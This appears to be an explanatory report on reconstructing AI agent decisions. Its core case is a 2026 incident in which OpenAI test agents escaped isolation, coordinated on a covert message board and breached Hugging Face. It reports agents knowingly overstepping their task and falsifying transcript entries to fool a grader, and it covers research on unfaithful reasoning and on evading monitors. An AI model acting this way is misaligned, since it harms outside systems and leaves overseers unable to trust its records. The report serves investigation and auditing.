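OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit known software flaws, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but all could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents found they could use this server as a message board, and they also used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and newly found vulnerabilities to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they took more credentials, private data and source code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released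 model.

The clearest contextual factor is that some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To establish this, OpenAI needed records of both earlier attempts and the board itself.

OpenAI also found evidence of a system factor. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In one of the training runs behind the model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents rose sharply as training went on. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this finding.

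The agents also believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks legitimately, but OpenAI ran no such check. An investigator could learn of this belief from the transcripts, but would need documentation of the test to discover that it was wrong. Joining the attack was a bad decision rather than a misunderstanding, since many agents wrote that it was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

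Ezell and colleagues use categories that describe the agent and its surroundings but have no obvious place for the people who supervised the test, although the aviation system they cite has separate levels for supervision and for the organization. The omission matters here because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

### Working from the victim's logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of the attacker's actions with more than 17,000 events. The company ran AI agents over the log to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days.

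Hugging Face first tried commercial models to analyze the log, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

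Hugging Face correctly concluded from these records that autonomous agents had carried out the attack. It couldn't identify the model, the agents' instructions or the organization running them, because none of that information reaches the target of an attack. Intentions are also hard to infer from actions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

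The transcripts partly support this view. METR describes one agent that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons but kept using stolen credentials. METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. It also found little reasoning about deceiving people, so some activity that looked like decoys from outside may have been failed experiments.

### How two investigations became one

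OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related requests connected with its package server. Staff traced the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. At that point, nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face.

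The connection came from files. OpenAI discovered that its agents had been storing material in an account on an outside service, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from that account. OpenAI's report lists three matches between the two companies' evidence:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The hostname of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
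- So did the same outside account.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because some of those the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. The hostname match is much harder to explain by coincidence. It was possible only because both companies had kept the actual values instead of just a summary such as "connection from an external server".

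OpenAI might have connected its agents to the intrusion sooner. They had been trying to fetch material from Hugging Face since 8 July, so when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, a search of the outside addresses the agents had tried to contact could have revealed the link. The search might have missed the traffic that passed through other services, but even a few matches would have been a reason to look further.

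| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Its own security alerts | An identity alert on 19 July | An agreement with OpenAI on 29 July |
| Main records | More than 17,000 events in the attacker's log | Internal logs, transcripts, training runs and files from the outside account | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board |
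| Strongest on | What the attacker did to its systems | How the attack connected the two companies | How agents cooperated and what reasons they gave |
| Could not see or did not cover | The model, its instructions and its operator | Any independent view of its own staff's decisions | Training, the response by OpenAI's staff, and events after 13 July |

The volume figures count different things. The part of the package server that served as the main board held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the letters agents used to mark messages. Most of those were fragments of larger files. After reassembling the fragments, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Counting every marked entry as a separate message would have overstated the combined total of files and messages by a factor of about 17.

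### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

METR evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studies ways to keep AI systems under control. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To find out how much this selection had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.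 The investigators could not have discovered this from the transcripts alone and needed the board as a second record.

OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose them with a simple text search for the board's address in ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July. The investigators then traced another 100 messages.

| Result of the second test | Messages |
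|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the board's activity. Based on the sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of messages these agents wrote, and about 86% to 97% for the share of exact actions captured.

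Much of the missing activity was lost when an agent's environment reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of its transcript. Messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board, and after one reset an agent found messages under its own name that were no longer in its transcript. Other transcripts ended early for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

The test measures coverage of the board only, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would appear in neither the text search nor the sample. Agents also communicated through other parts of the server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized communication on the server. METR considers this plausible but did not check it closely.

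Tracing messages took this much work because agents had chosen the names on them. If OpenAI had given each run its own credential and the server had logged it with every entry, a simple lookup would have shown who wrote a message. On 13 July, some agents began to solve the same problem for their own purposes by publishing keys and signing messages. Nineteen agents did this, and they signed 429 messages in total.

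### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those times within the available time and computing budget. They therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in the response from a website, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw time $t_a$ at step $a$ and time $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $i$ between them is

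$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. The formula gives 10:10 for step 120, but it relies on every step taking equally long. If step 110 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, step 120 happened at about 10:23.

The investigators tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so this test mostly covers the easy cases. As a separate check, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, an agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times were correct to within seconds. For the other ten, the investigators had estimated the times, and were correct to within a few minutes.

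The results also agree well with OpenAI's own timeline. OpenAI dates the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and METR puts it at around 16:00. Both place the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, though OpenAI counts 14 credentials and METR two. METR took some technical details from the companies' timelines, so its timeline is not fully independent of OpenAI's.

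A timing error of a few minutes matters little in a three-day attack, but it can reverse the apparent order of two events. METR tried to establish which agent first falsified an entry in its transcript. At least three agents appear to have done so shortly before the one whose method spread across the board. METR can't tell whether the earlier methods failed to spread or its estimated times are wrong.

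### AI agents as readers

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators couldn't read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to warn a human, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

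METR acknowledges that some of this went badly. One reading agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries missed those made by the agent that had founded the board.

The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reading agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reading agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. A second reading by the same model is therefore a poor check on the first.

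GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for their analysis, had also taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had. Like Hugging Face, they ran into safety filters at first, until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without the filters. OpenAI supplied the evidence, the model that analyzed it and the computing budget for an investigation of its own agents. Hugging Face avoided that dependence by using GLM-5.2, but only because the commercial models had refused.

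The best-supported figures are those the investigators could check against a known answer, such as the 20 exact times. Their account of the agents' motives is less well supported. They had reading agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The reading agents classified about 60 as joining mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, and about 30 as joining mainly to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels in detail. OpenAI's report places more emphasis on the search for solutions, so the relative importance of the two motives remains uncertain.

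### Falsified entries

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool-call entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have printed one word appears to have printed another. The agents wanted to convince an imagined grader that they had solved their tasks legitimately. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize, but more careful falsification would be harder to find.

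OpenAI's report, published the same day, appears to contradict this. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

Whether the two claims conflict depends on which logs OpenAI means. METR guesses that a grader, if OpenAI had used one, would have read the same kind of transcript that the investigators received. If so, the grader would have received the falsified entries, and OpenAI's statement would be wrong for at least 96 transcripts.

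OpenAI may have meant only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. In that case both claims would be true, because the log would have accurately stored false information. METR didn't find a successful case of an agent changing a stored entry, though it couldn't rule one out. Or OpenAI's monitors may use a separate record, captured where the agents couldn't interfere with it. No grader read transcripts in this test, but that doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's statement also covers monitors.

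METR's claim has better published support, because METR describes particular entries and how the investigators found them. OpenAI doesn't identify the logs or explain how it checked them. OpenAI could resolve the question by comparing the falsified entries METR found with the same calls in the logs its monitors use. Neither report includes such a comparison.

### The terms of access

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour and that the results would inform its own report. The agreement covered seven questions about the attack, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation, and how the behaviour arose in training.

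OpenAI also set the period covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the period formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package server and, with it, the earlier message board.

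The investigators could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems or question the research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

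METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, with good reason. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, let them interview nine researchers in some depth, and twice invited them back when they reported that their data was incomplete. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries.

The terms are still too narrow for a full investigation. The company whose agents caused the incident decided which questions outsiders could ask and excluded the conduct of its own staff. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

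OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. In its report, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, a different role from that of an investigator reporting to the public.

### Missing records and missed warnings

Better records would not have prevented all of OpenAI's failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own report, says the company missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

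Heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down, and on 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff replaced the server and fixed the flaws they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the board existed or why it mattered, although staff had identified it on 27 June.

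The advice on 27 June was in effect a decision to let the run continue. A decision record would have included who gave the advice, what they had seen and why they considered the run safe. Staff who opened the case on 5 July could then have found the board in the earlier record. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and nobody stopped it after the alert on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule addresses the failure to stop the test more directly than another alert would.

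One gap is the cause of a sudden stop that may have been an intervention. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. All 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning, and activity fell sharply afterwards. METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs, but doesn't know what it was. OpenAI would want to know whether an automatic safeguard limited the damage, and so should be kept, or whether an unrelated fault happened to slow the attack.

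| What went wrong | Type | What would have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators had to estimate when actions took place | Record missing or not retrieved | An exact time stored with every tool call |
| Resets erased parts of transcripts | Missing record | A copy of each entry sent to separate storage before the next action |
| Investigators had to search for the authors of messages | Missing record | A separate credential for each run, logged by the package server |
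| Nobody has explained why many agents stopped on 12 July | Missing or undisclosed record | An intervention log with the time, cause and authority for each stop |
| Some tool-call entries were false | False record | A second record of each command and result, captured beyond the agents' reach |
| Agents had administrator access to the board's server before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July | Record open to alteration | Regular copies in storage that accepts only additions |
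| Investigators saw almost nothing from before 6 July | Record outside their access | An export from the old server's storage, which OpenAI says it preserved |
| OpenAI took four days to connect Hugging Face's announcement with its own agents | Record missing or not searched | A searchable list of the outside addresses each run tried to contact |
| A team saw the message board and unauthorized internet access around 26 May | Warning not acted on | The evidence existed; staff needed a rule for reporting it to those who could stop the runs |
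| Staff let a run continue on 27 June after finding the board | Warning not acted on | The evidence existed; staff needed a rule to pause the run, and a record of their reasons if they did not |
| Tests resumed on 7 July, two days after staff found that agents controlled the server | Warning only partly acted on | The evidence existed; the decision to resume needed a review that included the June findings |

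## Testing whether the records answer the questions

Investigators found most of the gaps in the July 2026 records after the attack, when they tried to answer questions and the information was missing. An operator can look for such gaps in advance, but checking that a trace exists won't reveal them. If decision 2071's authority field were blank, the decision would still have a trace, and nobody would notice the gap until they needed to know who had authorized the deletion.

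### DEMM-Bench

DEMM-Bench, a benchmark by Solozobov, measures how often judging a record by its presence alone leads to a wrong conclusion about what it can answer. It has 64 synthetic cases, each with an agent's decision, some records of that decision, and a question about the decision.

The benchmark covers eight kinds of evidence: reasoning logs, message and action traces, chains from intent to execution, signed delegation tokens, provenance graphs (which link results to the steps that produced them), ledgers of a model's life cycle, tool firewall logs, and capability tokens with replay data. A scorer judges whether the evidence establishes eight properties:

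- who acted
- on whose authority
- what action the agent requested and what ran
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data and tools it touched
- which versions of the model and prompt were in use
- how strongly the evidence is verified

Each kind of evidence appears once intact and once in each of seven damaged forms. The table lists the simple checks that wrongly accepted the evidence as sufficient.

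| Condition | What changes | Checks that wrongly accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | None |
| Missing delegation | The chain of authority is gone | Trace, schema, ledger |
| Missing policy | The rules and policy decisions are gone | Trace, schema, ledger |
| Conflicting identity | Fields disagree about who acted or approved | Trace, schema, ledger |
| Missing context | The model version, prompt version and tool list are gone | Trace, schema |
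| Final action only | Everything before the final action is gone | Trace, schema |
| Partial graph | Some links between records are gone | Trace, ledger |
| Documents only | Only paperwork written afterwards remains | Schema |

The trace check accepts any case with a trace linked to the decision. The schema check accepts any record in a valid format, and the ledger check accepts any signed or hash-chained entry.

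Solozobov uses two main measures. The overclaim rate is the share of cases that a scorer wrongly calls sufficient:

$$\text{Overclaim rate} = \frac{\text{cases called sufficient that lack a required property}}{\text{all cases judged}}$$

Property Sufficiency Accuracy is the share of individual properties that a scorer judges correctly:

$$\text{PSA} = \frac{\text{correct property judgements}}{\text{all property judgements}}$$

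Partial evidence counts as insufficient in both measures. A scorer that always answered "insufficient" would have an overclaim rate of zero, so that rate means little without the second measure.

The trace and schema checks each overclaimed on 48 of the 64 cases (75%), and the ledger check on 32 (50%). These percentages depend heavily on which conditions Solozobov chose. Each check gave the same verdict on all eight cases within a condition, so the 64 cases amount to eight distinct results per check. The trace check overclaimed on 75% because a trace survived in six of the seven damaged forms. Its rate would have been lower if the benchmark had included more conditions that removed the trace.

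Solozobov's own scorer, which assesses each property separately, produced no overclaims. The paper describes the scorer's default answer of "insufficient" as ruling them out "by construction". Two stricter checks, one requiring four familiar documents and the other applying a validator designed for each kind of evidence, also produced none. All three accepted exactly the eight complete cases, so the property scorer was no better than the others at deciding whether a case was sufficient.

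The scorer has the advantage of being able to identify what is missing, but it judged only 288 of 512 properties correctly, a mean accuracy of 56.25%. It was right about who acted in 48 of 64 cases. A rule that always answered "sufficient" would have done equally well, because the evidence on that property was complete in 48 cases. The scorer was right about what the agent requested and what ran in only 16 cases.

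### Working through one case

Solozobov doesn't include a full case, but decision 2071 can serve as an example. Suppose its record loses the policy evidence: the rule set version, the two clauses, their scores and the threshold. The record still contains the agent, the context, the manager's authority, the proposed deletion, the verdict and the move to quarantine. An auditor asks which rule caused the replacement.

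The trace check still returns "sufficient" because a trace is linked to the decision. The schema check does too if the format treats the policy fields as optional, and the ledger check does because it finds a hash-chained entry. All three results are overclaims, because the auditor can see that the runtime replaced the deletion but not which rule caused it. The team would also have had no basis for the next day's rule change.

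The property scorer would correctly classify the case as insufficient, but it might misidentify what is missing. Across the eight cases with missing policy evidence, it scored 24 of 64 properties correctly, so a team that relied on its report could spend time looking for fields the records already contain.

Solozobov alone wrote the benchmark's cases, the rules that label them and the model of decision properties behind the scorer. The labels agree perfectly across two passes, but both passes apply the same rules, so the agreement shows only that the software is consistent. People might disagree about whether partial evidence is enough. Solozobov acknowledges these limits and notes that someone who doesn't use his model could build a better scorer. The benchmark demonstrates the container fallacy clearly, but it can't show how often real auditors commit it.

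### What common trace formats leave out

Solozobov's other test, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, checks seven similar properties in sample traces in six formats, including those of Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Property | Formats in which the sample was sufficient |
|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 of 6 |
| Inputs | 5 of 6, and partly in the other |
| Who operated the agent | 5 of 6 |
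| What the agent was authorized to do | 5 of 6 |
| Policy applied | 3 of 6 |
| State afterwards | 3 of 6, and partly in one other |
| The model's reasoning | 0 of 6 |

The study used one handmade example per format, so the differences may come from the examples. The Bedrock sample did well on policy because it included a step that named "refund-policy-v3", and it would have failed without that step.

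Solozobov applied the same test to public reports of the Replit database deletion. The policy and the agent's authorization were missing from the reports, and the inputs and the resulting state were only partly recoverable. Replit's internal logs may contain more.

### What the 617 findings count

*Auditable Agents* reports 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. Nian and colleagues took the figure from an archived scan by a tool that inspects source code for security flaws, so it isn't a count of missing records. The tool, described in *Agent Audit* (2026), reads Python and configuration files without running the agent. It looks for problems such as database queries that an attacker could manipulate, or agents that don't authenticate each other.

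About 64% of the findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The scan rated 269 findings as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues state that these findings measure security and do not directly measure auditability. They argue that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but nobody in this scan tried to answer an auditor's question from a log, so the number of findings in a project does not show whether it keeps good records.

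The paper also tests a method for identifying which agent wrote a text when logs are missing. The method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's text as it is written, which an investigator with the right key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The method must be in place before the incident, and it can't show whether an agent followed a rule.

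### MI9's synthetic traces

Wang and colleagues evaluated their MI9 framework on 1,000 synthetic scenarios and reported a high detection rate with few false alarms. A language model wrote the agents' traces, and MI9 applied fixed rules to them. The test can show that the rules detect the patterns they describe when the necessary events are present, but not whether a real agent's software would record those events.

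MI9 depends on what each agent framework exposes. Some frameworks report an agent's plans and memory reads, while others mainly expose its actions. A rule about goal changes might therefore work on a synthetic trace but have nothing to check in a real one.

Wang and colleagues also claim that late events can make MI9 miss a violation but never report a false one. This seems hard to reconcile with their rule that a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. If the manager approved in time but the event arrived late, the deadline would pass and MI9 could report a violation that never happened. Tests that deliberately delay and delete events would reveal more about this than additional scenarios with complete traces.

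### Finding the decisive step

An investigator with a complete trace still has to find the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can find that step. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

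$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this definition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. Suppose the database agent searched for inactive accounts with the wrong date at step 3, then proposed to delete the results at step 7 without checking them. Correcting either step would have saved the active accounts, but Zhang and colleagues would choose step 3. A team that wants to improve its runtime may care more about step 7, where a check could have caught the error.

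The definition refers to a hypothetical corrected run, but the labels came from people reading the logs. Three experts spent about 84 hours on them, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels. They then discussed the disputed cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake. Giving it the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. No single method achieved both figures, though they are often quoted together. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and in logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the exact step. The methods were more useful in aggregate, since each correctly identified the agent that most often caused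 failures in one system.

Later methods have done much better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 50.0% in identifying the step, after software removes irrelevant parts of the trace. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% accuracy in identifying the step on the part of Who&When that contains automatically generated systems. Those logs have at most ten steps, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a run with hundreds of steps.

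The second result is more relevant to record design because the researchers kept the model the same and changed how it read the trace. Organizing the log as a graph of which steps influenced others, and letting the model explore it, raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2%. Structured logs also worked better than raw transcripts. Causal links in a decision trace could therefore help a reader find a mistake, as well as show that records belong together.

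*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can inflate these scores. If most labels fall near the start, a program that always guesses step 2 can score well. The paper therefore reports accuracy as a gain over a guess based on position alone. It also cites studies that cast doubt on whether a failed run has a single decisive step.

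Another benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), supports that doubt. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests on newer and larger datasets but keeps only runs with a single error. It describes the task as nearly solved for single agents, so it uses 1,750 multi-agent runs from one dataset and 219 from another. An investigator can't limit cases to those with a single error, and should expect to find several mistakes that contributed to an incident.

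### The agent's recorded reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but investigators can't assume that this text explains the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether such text includes the real cause of an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it.

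Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where an unintended shortcut earned a high reward. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most of the tasks. An investigator who read only the reasoning would usually have missed why the model acted as it did.

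The models could easily answer these questions without writing out their reasoning, which limits how far the result applies to agents. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to complete without it, because the text then contains work the model needs, and that work is harder to hide. An agent planning a long series of tool calls is closer to this situation than a model answering a multiple-choice question.

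The July 2026 transcripts are good evidence for keeping the reasoning, because the agents' commands alone could not have shown that many of the agents considered the attack to be outside their task. If the operator deletes the reasoning, nobody can recover that evidence from the effects of the commands.

But this text can be more useful for some models than for others. OpenAI has said that monitorability, the degree to which a reader can detect important features of a model's behaviour from its reasoning and other outputs, decreased in GPT-6 Astra. So investigators shouldn't assume that Astra's reasoning is as revealing as that of the models in the July attack. The absence of any sign of a harmful motive in Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be for a more monitorable model.

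Training can also make a model harder to monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for writing about misbehaviour could teach it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. The record of a policy update should therefore show whether training rewarded or penalized the content of the model's reasoning.

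A decision record should store the reasoning in its own field, labelled as the model's statement. Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning the model. Suppose the database agent wrote that it chose deletion because the accounts were inactive, but its context also included a document with an instruction to delete them. If the agent proposed deletion in 20 of 50 reruns with the document and 4 of 50 without it, the document influenced the choice, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. The reruns require the exact context and a working copy of the same model.

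### A reconstruction drill

None of these studies asked an outsider to reconstruct a real intervention from an operator's records. A team can test this itself with a small exercise:

1. Pick 20 past interventions at random from the whole retention period. An organizer outside the operating team should make the selection, so that the team can't improve the records first.
2. Prepare an answer key from other evidence, such as the database's logs, the harness's records and signed approvals. If nobody can establish an answer, mark it as unknown.
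3. Give a reviewer who has never worked on the system only the audit export. The reviewer can't ask the team questions or open its internal tools.
4. Ask the same six questions about each intervention, from what the agent saw to what changed afterwards. The reviewer must cite a record for every answer and may reply "cannot tell".
5. Score each answer as correct, cannot tell, or wrong. Where the key has no answer, count "cannot tell" as the honest response and check any other answer for unsupported assumptions.

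At 27 minutes per case, as in the Who&When labelling, the reviewer would need about nine hours. The results might look like this:

| Question | Correct | Cannot tell | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| What did it try to do? | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Which rule fired? | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Who had authority? | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| What happened instead? | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| What changed afterwards? | 12 | 7 | 1 |

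The reviewer answered 90 of 120 questions correctly, or 75%. But the reviewer identified the authority correctly in only nine interventions, and so could have fully reconstructed at most nine from the records. The team should report the results for each question separately, along with the number of interventions for which all six answers were correct.

"Cannot tell" answers and wrong answers call for different repairs. The eight "cannot tell" answers about authority suggest a missing field or a broken link. The four wrong answers about what happened may be more dangerous, because the reviewer thought the records were sufficient. The reviewer may have read "replace" in the verdict and assumed that the replacement succeeded. If so, the team should make the outcome field harder to overlook or explicitly mark unconfirmed outcomes.

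The organizer can also remove a field from a few copies of the records, as DEMM-Bench does, and see whether the reviewer notices. The organizer should score these copies separately from the 20 real cases. To find out whether the agent's reasoning helps, the organizer can withhold it at first, collect the reviewer's answers, and then provide the reasoning and let the reviewer revise those answers. If correct answers become wrong, the reviewer is probably trusting the reasoning too much.

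Even if the reviewer identified all 20 attempted actions correctly, the true failure rate for that question could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The drill also starts from recorded interventions, so it can't find any that the runtime never logged. The organizer could add a few irreversible actions from the database's own log and ask the reviewer to find the decision behind each. After the team repairs a gap, the next drill should use new cases and a new reviewer, since the first reviewer knows how the system works.

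## What laws and standards require

Records are sufficient if they let a reviewer answer all six questions in the drill, but Solozobov notes that sufficient records are not necessarily legally adequate. Records that meet the legal requirements but are insufficient are probably more common, because most AI laws describe what logs are for, or which incidents a company must report, and let the company choose the fields. An operator could comply and still be unable to show why decision 2071 ended in a quarantine.

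### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act places its logging duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, and Annex I covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety legislation. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many guides still give the original start date for most of these duties, 2 August 2026.

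Many agents will never count as high-risk. Clearing out inactive customer accounts is not a use listed in Annex III, so the logging duties probably wouldn't cover decision 2071. They would cover an agent that ranked job applicants. Annex III also lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the property insurance in Bhadane and colleagues' examples.

The Omnibus postponed the logging duties but not the duty to report serious incidents. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, which defers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, where the logging duties are. The reporting duty is in Article 73, in a different chapter, and has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the test for whether a system is high-risk is in the deferred section 1. It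 is therefore hard to see which systems Article 73 covers before December 2027.

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline. A company that relies on this exemption needs a dated history of changes to its model, prompts and rules, because it may have to show that none of the changes was significant.

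### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) monitor it after release
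- helping the deployer (the organization that uses it) monitor its operation

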